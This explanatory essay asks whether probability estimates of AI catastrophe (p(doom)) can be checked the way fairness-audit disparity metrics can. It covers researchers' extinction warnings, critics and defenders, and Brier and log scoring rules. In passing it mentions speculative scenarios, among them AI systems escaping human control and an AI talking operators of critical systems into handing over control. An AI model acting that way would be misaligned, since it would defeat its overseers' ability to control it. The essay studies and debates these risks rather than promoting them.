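# Can Forecasts of AI Catastrophe Be Checked as Measured Disparities Can?

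## Two ways of putting a number on harm from AI

Researchers quantify actual or possible harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. AI ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use, such as tools that screen job applicants or score loan requests, and they measure how differently a system treats different groups of people. Many AI safety researchers worry that systems nobody has built yet could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. They express the danger of this unprecedented outcome as a probability. The two groups of researchers disagree about much, including whether such a probability measures anything.

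### Disparity metrics

A *disparity metric* is a number that compares how a system treats two groups, or how often it makes errors about them. Suppose a company uses a hiring tool to pick applicants for interview, and the tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is about 0.67. Subtracting one rate from the other instead gives a gap of 10 percentage points. Dividing group B's 80 rejections by group A's 70 gives a ratio of about 1.14, which makes the disparity look much smaller even though the counts are the same.

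A *fairness audit* is a study that computes disparity metrics for a particular system on particular data. For the hiring tool, an auditor needs to know who applied, which group each person belongs to and what the tool decided. With those records, the metrics take minutes to compute, but interpreting them takes longer. Even if the tool were equally likely to pick from either group, a sample of only a hundred applicants per group would show a gap at least this wide by chance about one time in ten. Selection rates also don't measure whether the tool chose well, so many auditors compare error rates instead, often using a *proxy label*, a recorded variable that stands in for the outcome of interest.

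### Subjective probabilities and p(doom)

A *subjective probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event, whether or not past frequencies exist for it. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year can point to records of thousands of similar drivers, but someone who gives two of her friends a 5% chance of marrying each other this year has no such records. Her number still has a definite meaning because it implies which bets she should accept. For example, she should pay up to £1, and no more, for a ticket worth £20 if the wedding happens.

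*p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Definitions of "doom" vary. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* defines it as a catastrophe severe enough to threaten human survival. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the word covers several paths to disaster, from people using AI to design biological weapons to AI systems escaping human control. AI researchers discussed such estimates with each other for years before most of the public heard of them.

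### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

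Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three.

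Coxon's post gives no percentage, and neither do his quoted remarks from the following days. He told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him calling the word doom "kind of silly". Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about future systems. In a follow-up post, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from systems that improve themselves. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

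Within two days, the number had begun to change as people repeated it. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes the figure correctly in its text, but the headline combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's name and deadline. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, so the headline shortens it by almost six years. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, drops the "more than" and adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger had not attached. On a *PBS NewsHour* broadcast available online from the public television station TPT, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter paraphrased Hubinger as saying "we think" the chance is above 10%. That slip is understandable, since Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that AI *could* kill all humans and switched to "I personally" only when he gave the number.

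Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views and mixed reactions. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change. Others suspected a sales pitch, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, an adviser to the United Nations, told the BBC that she was "shocked" and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". But Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity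 vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His finances bear on his sincerity, but not on whether Hubinger's 10% is too high or too low.

### Comparing two people's numbers

The reporters' small changes matter because a probability applies to one particular event, and the deadline is part of what defines that event. Later that month, the economist Tim Harford recalled in the *Financial Times* how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with experts whose predictions were too vague for anyone to hold them to account. Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Few of the best-known numbers for AI catastrophe have both an objective measure and a deadline.

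| Source of the number | Number | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | "the risk" | none given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
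| AIRO | under 0.5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Harford |
| AIRO | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Harford |

AIRO, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, is a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. Its two rows concern the same event, but the upper bound on the probability is ten times higher when the deadline is twenty years later. AIRO also puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, so the number also depends on which causes are included.

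If every way for event X to happen is also a way for event Y to happen, Y is at least as probable as X, so different numbers for the two events don't necessarily conflict. One person could hold both Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Hubinger's "over 10%" chance of extinction, because extinction is surely one way for things to go really badly and there are many others. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* rephrased Amodei's words as "a society-ending disaster", which is narrower than what he said. A reader who took that wording as his would be comparing a different event with extinction.

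Hubinger and AIRO, on the other hand, do disagree, although their events and deadlines differ. If AI kills everyone by 2036, then it has also killed a billion people by 2050. Hubinger must therefore give the milder and later event more than 10%, and AIRO gives it less than 5%. (This assumes that AIRO's question covers any death toll of a billion or more.)

Conditions work in a similar way. If the chance of extinction is 10% without proper safeguards and zero with them, and there is a 50% chance that somebody builds them, the overall chance is 5%. Someone who reads Maxwell's version of Hubinger's statement could halve the number in good faith.

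Words like "could" and "strong chance" make forecasts impossible to compare. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both sincerely say that AI could kill everyone. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Four senses of "checkable"

Axios' journalists urged readers to take the Anthropic warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". People who say something like this about a number may have any of four checks in mind, and a number can pass one and fail another.

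*Resolution* means settling a claim by observing whether the event happened. If a football supporter predicts that her team will reach the playoffs, her claim resolves by the end of the season. If she gives a 70% chance and the team misses out, the question still resolves, but her 70% is not refuted, because she allowed for a miss three times in ten. Checking the hiring tool requires no waiting, because the 30 and the 20 are already on file. Hubinger's event has a deadline in 2036, but as Harford points out, setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

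A *track record* is a forecaster's scores on questions that have already resolved. We can't check today whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow is right, but we can check whether it rained on about three in ten of the past days for which the same weather service gave 30%. This tests the forecaster, and it supports a new forecast only as far as the new question resembles the old ones. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by AI researchers have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

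*Reproduction* means that another person obtains the same number from the same data and procedure. Two auditors who divide the same two rates from the same applicant records should both get 0.67, and if they don't, one can find the other's mistake. Hubinger's post gives a number but no procedure, so a second person who arrives at 2% has no calculation of Hubinger's to check.

*Validity* is the degree to which a number measures what people say it measures. Suppose a hospital publishes an average waiting time of 40 minutes but starts the clock only when a nurse registers the patient. Anybody with the hospital's log can reproduce the 40 minutes, but the figure omits the hour that some patients spent queuing before registration. The hiring ratio can have the same problem. If group B's applicants mostly applied for the post with the fewest openings, the ratio of 0.67 may reflect the shortage of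 vacancies more than any bias in the tool. A probability of extinction may reflect its author's temperament or social circle more than the technology.

Critics of p(doom) draw on all four. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". In the same article Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts talk of an unfathomable superintelligence in casual conversation but wants measurable evidence before anyone legislates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the forecasters' numbers mislead, though unintentionally.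 Defenders answer that forecasters can build track records on questions that do resolve, including questions about smaller AI disasters, and that some scoring methods favour people who state what they really believe. They add that governments have to decide before the outcome is known, whether or not anyone names a probability. Critics of the audits say that a disparity metric depends on which groups the auditor compares and what counts as an error, so a number that anybody can recompute may still rest on choices that other people would have made differently.

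## The charge that catastrophe probabilities are rhetoric

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the charge in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that nobody has given a sceptic good reason to accept any particular probability of human extinction from AI. They ask readers to imagine them announcing an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Most people would want to see the evidence before taking that figure seriously. They reissued the essay with a new preface in autumn 2026 because, they wrote, p(doom) was shaping public debate more than ever.

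### Three routes to a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory, or her own judgement. An insurer uses past frequencies from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a frequency for it, such as all drivers in the same city. No rule determines which class is correct, so he could just as well use drivers of the same age. But Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change an estimate of accident risk by only 20% or so. Two insurers whose estimates differ that little, such as 5% and 6%, can both stay in business.

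The choice of comparison matters more in politics. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock on the possibility of Greece leaving the eurozone, which no country had done by 2015. Tetlock thought a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the two main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

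A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He needs no records of earlier jewel thieves because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and that he can predict everything about the man's behaviour except where the jewel will turn up. AI forecasters have no theory like this. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find both assumptions weak, and neither concerns whether people would stay in control.

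The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to explain why, and doctors are right to listen to her because her intuition comes from seeing hundreds of patients. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people often can't explain sound intuitions. But they argue that judgement still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and that calling an estimate "subjective" merely excuses the forecaster from producing either.

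Narayanan and Kapoor looked for such a basis in the written explanations from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022. AI experts and *superforecasters* (generalists selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) estimated risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped for quantitative models but found speculation. Participants suggested that an AI system might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave people alone. Their risk estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

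### Estimating an impact that nobody has seen

Narayanan and Kapoor accept probability estimates for some events that nobody has observed, such as an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe by raising enough dust to darken the skies for a long time and ruin the world's agriculture.

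Some invented figures show how the two parts fit together. Suppose impacts of a certain energy happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes them ten times rarer. If a catastrophe takes a million times that energy, such an impact should happen about once in a million years, which is a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century. A critic can count the impacts again, question the assumed link between energy and frequency, or redo the dust calculation, and anyone can see how much the probability changes.

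Plenty of data wouldn't be enough without the physics. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, illustrates this with terrorism. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that larger death tolls became rarer in a regular way. Titotal extended this trend to a death toll equal to the world's population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of a terrorist attack causing human extinction in the next 50 years. Titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The trend holds over about three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it across seven more. If the trend bent slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times smaller.

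The asteroid estimate is also well grounded only for the natural risk of an impact, which doesn't depend on human decisions. As titotal notes, there are no reliable data on whether people would manage to deflect an asteroid that was heading for Earth. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI risk has no such natural part, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity.

### From fears to numbers and back

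Narayanan and Kapoor's charge of rhetoric concerns what happens to the probabilities after experts state them. They argue that experts turn "vague intuitions and fears" into numbers that look precise, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague intuitions and fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who said while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission that her p(doom) of 15% made her a techno-optimist, though many experts would call that figure an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term "techno-optimist" for people whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%.

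The first step, turning a fear into a number, can also go wrong. Titotal quotes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, asked 912 college graduates for the probability of various disasters by 2100. The median answer for extinction caused by AI was 2%, or 1 in 50. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The new wording made the estimate 600,000 times smaller, although respondents had no new information about AI. Titotal attributes the change to *anchoring*, the tendency of people who are unsure to give estimates close to a number they have just heard.

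The result shows that someone can answer "2%" without having had a figure near 2% in mind beforehand. But the respondents were members of the public, many of whom had probably never thought about the question, so specialists' estimates might not move as far.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people stated their fear of AI catastrophe plainly. "Let's just cut the charade of quantification!" they write. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 but call it "admirably blunt". It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it gave no number for that risk.

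### Who ends up giving the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high because of who produces them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do terrible things. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to signal commitment to the cause. Forecasting has a related problem, because many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extinction risks very seriously.

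Selection can raise a group's average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%, for an average of 2.9%. If half of the worried students and one in fifty of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 50 people who say 20% and 18 who say 1%. A survey of these 68 people would give an average of about 15%.

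The same arithmetic would apply if the worried students were right, however. People who understand a danger better than others may be more likely to work on it. Selection is a good reason not to treat a survey of AI safety researchers as a survey of informed people in general, but it doesn't show whether 2.9% or 15% is closer to the truth. Other biases could make estimates too low. Titotal mentions people's habit of expecting the future to resemble the present, and their wish to avoid distressing information. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set this aside because people are using high estimates to argue for restricting everyone else's freedom, and they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restrictions.

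### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Their conclusion is narrower than the word "charade" suggests. They object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, but not to academics or companies making them, and they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They also accept that better evidence could one day change their minds. In the 2026 preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they add that putting numbers on forecasts is generally a good thing. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts for forecasts about AI, and he considers the panel extremely valuable.

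Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects, because a forecaster can build up a relevant record on them. But they found that even a question of this kind could resolve clearly and still be of little use to policymakers. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they didn't think passing those exams would amount to parity in any sense that matters to a government.

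### Other critics from AI ethics

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), makes a broader attack on prediction. According to El Español's *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026), she holds that every prediction is a conjecture, contains wishes, involves power relations, has limits nobody can overcome and can do harm. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) tells readers to ask where a forecast comes from, who gains if people believe it, and whether it is "a number pulled out of thin air". Her example is a forecast of a more than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, so she too used the shortened deadline.

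She applies the argument to extinction estimates in a passage of the book that The Irish Times quotes. One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200, while a larger group of superforecasters and other experts gave a 2.1% chance that one kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Véliz concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless." Part of that gap could come from the extra century the first forecast covers. She also writes that the superforecasters are probably more accurate, but she would have no reason to prefer them if we were entirely clueless.

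Véliz's general claim that predictions are guesses applies to good forecasts as well. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets* (2026), she discusses a weather app whose 60% forecasts turn out right about 60% of the time. She still calls its forecast an educated guess, because only the past and present contain facts. That is fair, but she uses a weather app herself, so an extinction estimate can't be faulted just for being a guess.

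Véliz also calls prediction "a command disguised as description". This fits an executive's announcement that everyone will soon use AI, because people who believe him may buy his product and make the forecast come true. People who believe an extinction forecast, by contrast, have a reason to prevent the outcome. Véliz replies that the fear itself raises the risk. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to those who don't deserve it.

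The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the charge more bluntly on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Hanna mocks writers who call themselves Bayesians, meaning people who try to revise their probabilities by a mathematical rule as evidence comes in. "These numbers are completely made up," she says. Some defenders would readily agree. Titotal traces the habit of using made-up numbers to an old blog post by Scott Alexander, a prominent writer in the same community, which argues that deciding with a made-up number can still be better than deciding with none. Titotal replies that a made-up number will probably be a bad one.

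Critics who make this charge often add that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is doing now. The publisher's cover text for Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) calls fears of an AI takeover "symptoms of the hype" that technology companies promote. In Véliz and Green's podcast conversation *Prophecy* (2026), Véliz says that people play existential threat as a "Trump card" and that it "puts the worry in the future".

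Whether an estimate has a basis and whether it distracts people are separate questions. If an estimate of AI extinction were as well grounded as the asteroid figure, newspapers might still write about it and ignore a discriminatory hiring tool. A baseless estimate, meanwhile, distracts nobody if it goes unread. We can check whether a number has a basis by looking at how its author arrived at it, but to find out whether it distracts people we would need evidence about how attention and money move.

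The communications researcher Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe how the AI safety community forms its beliefs, pointing to its "cohesive, interwoven social structures of knowledge-production and community-building". Narayanan and Kapoor quote this phrase and think it helps explain why forecasting became so important in AI safety, while other scientists rely more on practices such as peer review. They also warn against rejecting a view just because its holders don't follow scientific convention.

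### An objection from the safety side

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for two decades, dislikes p(doom), though some people assume he invented it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a thread in which he complains that people trade these numbers like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He adds that most people lack the training to give such a number meaningfully. He doesn't force his own intuitions into numerical form, because he thinks doing so may distort them.

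He also objects that "people with the same numbers may have wildly different models". Suppose Ann and Ben both say 10%. Ann is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but she gives only a 10% chance that governments will let anybody build it. Ben is sure that somebody will build it, and he gives a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Ann will want to defend the ban she expects, and Ben will want more research on making the system safe, but a listener can't infer either priority from "10%" alone.

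For this reason Yudkowsky wants any estimate of the probability of doom to be conditional on what people do. He would prefer to ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Several readers on the forum found this question no clearer. One asked whose policy he meant, and another asked how low the probability of extinction must fall before a policy counts as preventing it. A third thought that anyone who discusses the risk of an AI takeover should be willing to give a bottom-line estimate.

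Yudkowsky's objection is useful evidence because he does not want to play down the danger. He also agrees that people should guess what will happen, but only after thinking through the underlying questions.

### Alexander's defence

Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, had already answered critics who say that probabilities make no sense for events that can happen only once. We can draw repeatedly from an urn of 400 white balls and 600 black ones and confirm that about 40% come out white, but we can't rerun the century to see how often AI destroys humanity. Alexander's first point is that words are vague. Reaching Mars by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 can both be called "very unlikely", but percentages can show how different the two chances are.

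Experts could tell that they disagreed with Lina Khan because she had put the probability of catastrophe at 15%. This is a good answer to the demand that people drop the numbers and state their fears in words.

Alexander also denies that giving a precise number means claiming precise knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. He says anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a number can ask. Governments should ask, because new evidence should affect the two estimates differently. After five heads in a row, you should expect heads from the biased coin more often than not, but you should still give the fair coin 50%.

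Alexander's main argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Suppose the team gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar number, the number changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who guessed. Alexander thinks a number with these properties deserves the name "probability", even though the president's term will happen only once. He jokes that anyone who still objects can call it a "shmrobability". He gives his own shmrobabilities of 66% that people land on Mars before 2050 and 20% that AI destroys all humans before 2100, and asks readers to treat them the same way.

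The 20% figure for AI lacks the support that the 17% figure has, though. Good forecasters haven't converged on a similar number for AI, and nobody has a long run of such cases to show whether the number is calibrated or whether people who rely on it do better. Alexander has shown that a probability for a single event can be an excellent guide when it comes from a tested forecaster on a familiar kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they deny that extinction from AI is a familiar kind of question.

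Alexander accepts that people should hold AI estimates more lightly than weather forecasts. He says that someone with no knowledge at all should give 50%, and that people find this absurd because they know relevant things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI seems more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. But 50% is hard to defend even with no knowledge, because someone who lists three possibilities (AI kills everyone, some people or nobody) has just as much reason to give each a third.

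The walnut example is more persuasive. It suggests that we can still learn something from weak reference classes, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class for AI is "a matter of degree, not kind". So the two sides disagree about how much we can learn from the available cases. The history of technology may be enough to make an estimate of 99% look silly. We would have to learn much more from it to tell 0.01% from 10%, and a government might well act differently on those two numbers.

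Alexander also rejects the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He says that citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe is a way to refer people to Bengio's arguments, just as saying "climatologists believe in global warming" refers them to the climatologists' arguments. But people defer to climatologists partly because climatologists have tested their models against observations. Bengio's estimate is a statement of his belief, and whether anyone else should share it depends on the arguments.

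### Is a missing outcome enough?

Harford retells a story from Véliz's book about the astrologer of King Louis XI, who correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. Louis decided to have him killed, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. The court could have checked this forecast, since it had a definite event and time, but it was also pure rhetoric, because he said it only to stay alive.

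Narayanan and Kapoor accept the asteroid estimate because other people can check what went into it, even though nobody would be left to score the forecast if an impact killed everyone. So a number isn't rhetoric merely because its outcome can't be observed. By that standard, the problem with AI estimates is that sceptics can check so little of what went into them.

Someone who would say 10% whatever researchers discovered, or who would demand the same law if the probability were 0.1%, is using the number as rhetoric. We can test for this by asking forecasters what would change their estimates. The tournament's organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, which is a bad sign, though they mostly heard one another's arguments and had few new events to respond to.

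Forecasters could also show more of how they reach their estimates. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* separates "ultimate" estimates, such as the probability of doom, from "proximate" ones, such as how often current methods for controlling AI systems fail. Researchers can measure those failure rates today. A forecaster who starts from them still needs several judgements to reach "15% chance of extinction". If she states each judgement, a sceptic can reject one and work out how the estimate changes.

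The same demand applies to the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster, and they promised to argue the point in a later essay. A reader replied that if forecasts of this risk are so unreliable, they can't be confident whether a policy would raise or lower it. "Likely" also expresses a probability, and omitting the number doesn't make it easier to check.

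## What scoring rules can detect

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate can still ask people to trust her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records have been invaluable in forecasting geopolitical events. But they argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no record can show whether someone exaggerates very small probabilities. Part of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

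### Two ways to score a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The best known is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If you forecast a 70% chance of rain and it rains, you score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, you score 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

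The *logarithmic score*, or log score, dates at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and takes the negative of that probability's natural logarithm so that lower is again better. A 70% forecast of rain scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it doesn't.

Here is a week of invented rain forecasts under both rules.

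| Day | Forecast | Rain? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Tuesday | 70% | yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Wednesday | 20% | no | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Thursday | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Friday | 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Friday's mistake accounts for more than half the total under either rule. A colleague who said 40% every day would have averaged 0.24 on the Brier score and 0.67 on the log score, so the first forecaster did much better.

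The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so someone who said 1% gets nearly the same score (0.98) as someone who said one in a million (almost exactly 1). Their log scores are 4.6 and 13.8, and someone who said zero gets an infinite log score.

### Why honesty pays

Gneiting and Raftery, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other answer gives her a worse expected score.

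The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q, but she says p. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. Her expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her forecast doesn't affect the last term, q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero if she says q and positive otherwise, so her best answer is q. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the slope to zero gives p = q.

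Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose we scored people by the absolute rather than squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she says 0%, she expects a penalty of only 0.30, so she does better by pretending to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery give a similar example for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper rules became a principled way of assessing forecasts in the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

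But the proof does not require q to be a reasonable belief. Someone who sincerely believes there is an 80% chance that aliens will land next year gets her best expected score by reporting 80%. She will find out that the belief was bad only when the outcome is known.

### Calibration

*Calibration* means that events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) notes that if it rained on only 20% of those days, listeners might do best to treat the forecaster's 30% as 20%. He reports that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

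Checking calibration requires many forecasts at each percentage. The forecaster in the table used each percentage only once, so the observed frequency for each was either 0% or 100%, and none of her forecasts matched it. Her colleague said 40% five times and it rained twice, so he looks perfectly calibrated, but that is no reason to prefer his forecasts.

The colleague would be a poor guide even with more data. Dawid points out that someone who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery call such forecasts "climatological" and say that they often lack *sharpness*, the concentration of a forecast on particular outcomes. A sharp forecast of rain is close to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

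Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The scores differ because the Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the calibration error, which is the average squared gap between each stated percentage and how often it rained on days with that forecast. The second measures how mixed the outcomes were among days with the same forecast.

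Dawid also describes a stricter calibration test. The tester may pick any set of days, provided he chooses each day using only what people knew the day before. In Foster and Hart's example, he could pick the days that follow a dry day. It rains on all of them, so the forecaster who says 50% fails badly. The same test could detect a forecaster who is calibrated over a thousand assorted questions but exaggerates on the fifty that are about AI.

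### What a forecaster can conclude about herself

A forecaster is *coherent* if her probabilities obey the laws of probability, which ensures that no set of bets she considers fair can guarantee her a loss. Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, including on any set of days that a tester picks in the way described above.

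Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, which is awkward for a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent. Suppose that each evening she names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and that over many days 80% of the maximums exceed it. An outsider would conclude that her figures are too low. But she already took all the earlier results into account in each forecast, so by her own probabilities the run is an enormous coincidence. Dawid thinks she should change her forecasts even though that makes her incoherent.

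In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replies that coherence demands very little. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. The paper and the comment both give us reason to be careful when a forecaster assures us that her 10% chance of catastrophe fits with everything else she believes. Even if it does, that is not evidence of how often such events happen.

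### Calibration without understanding

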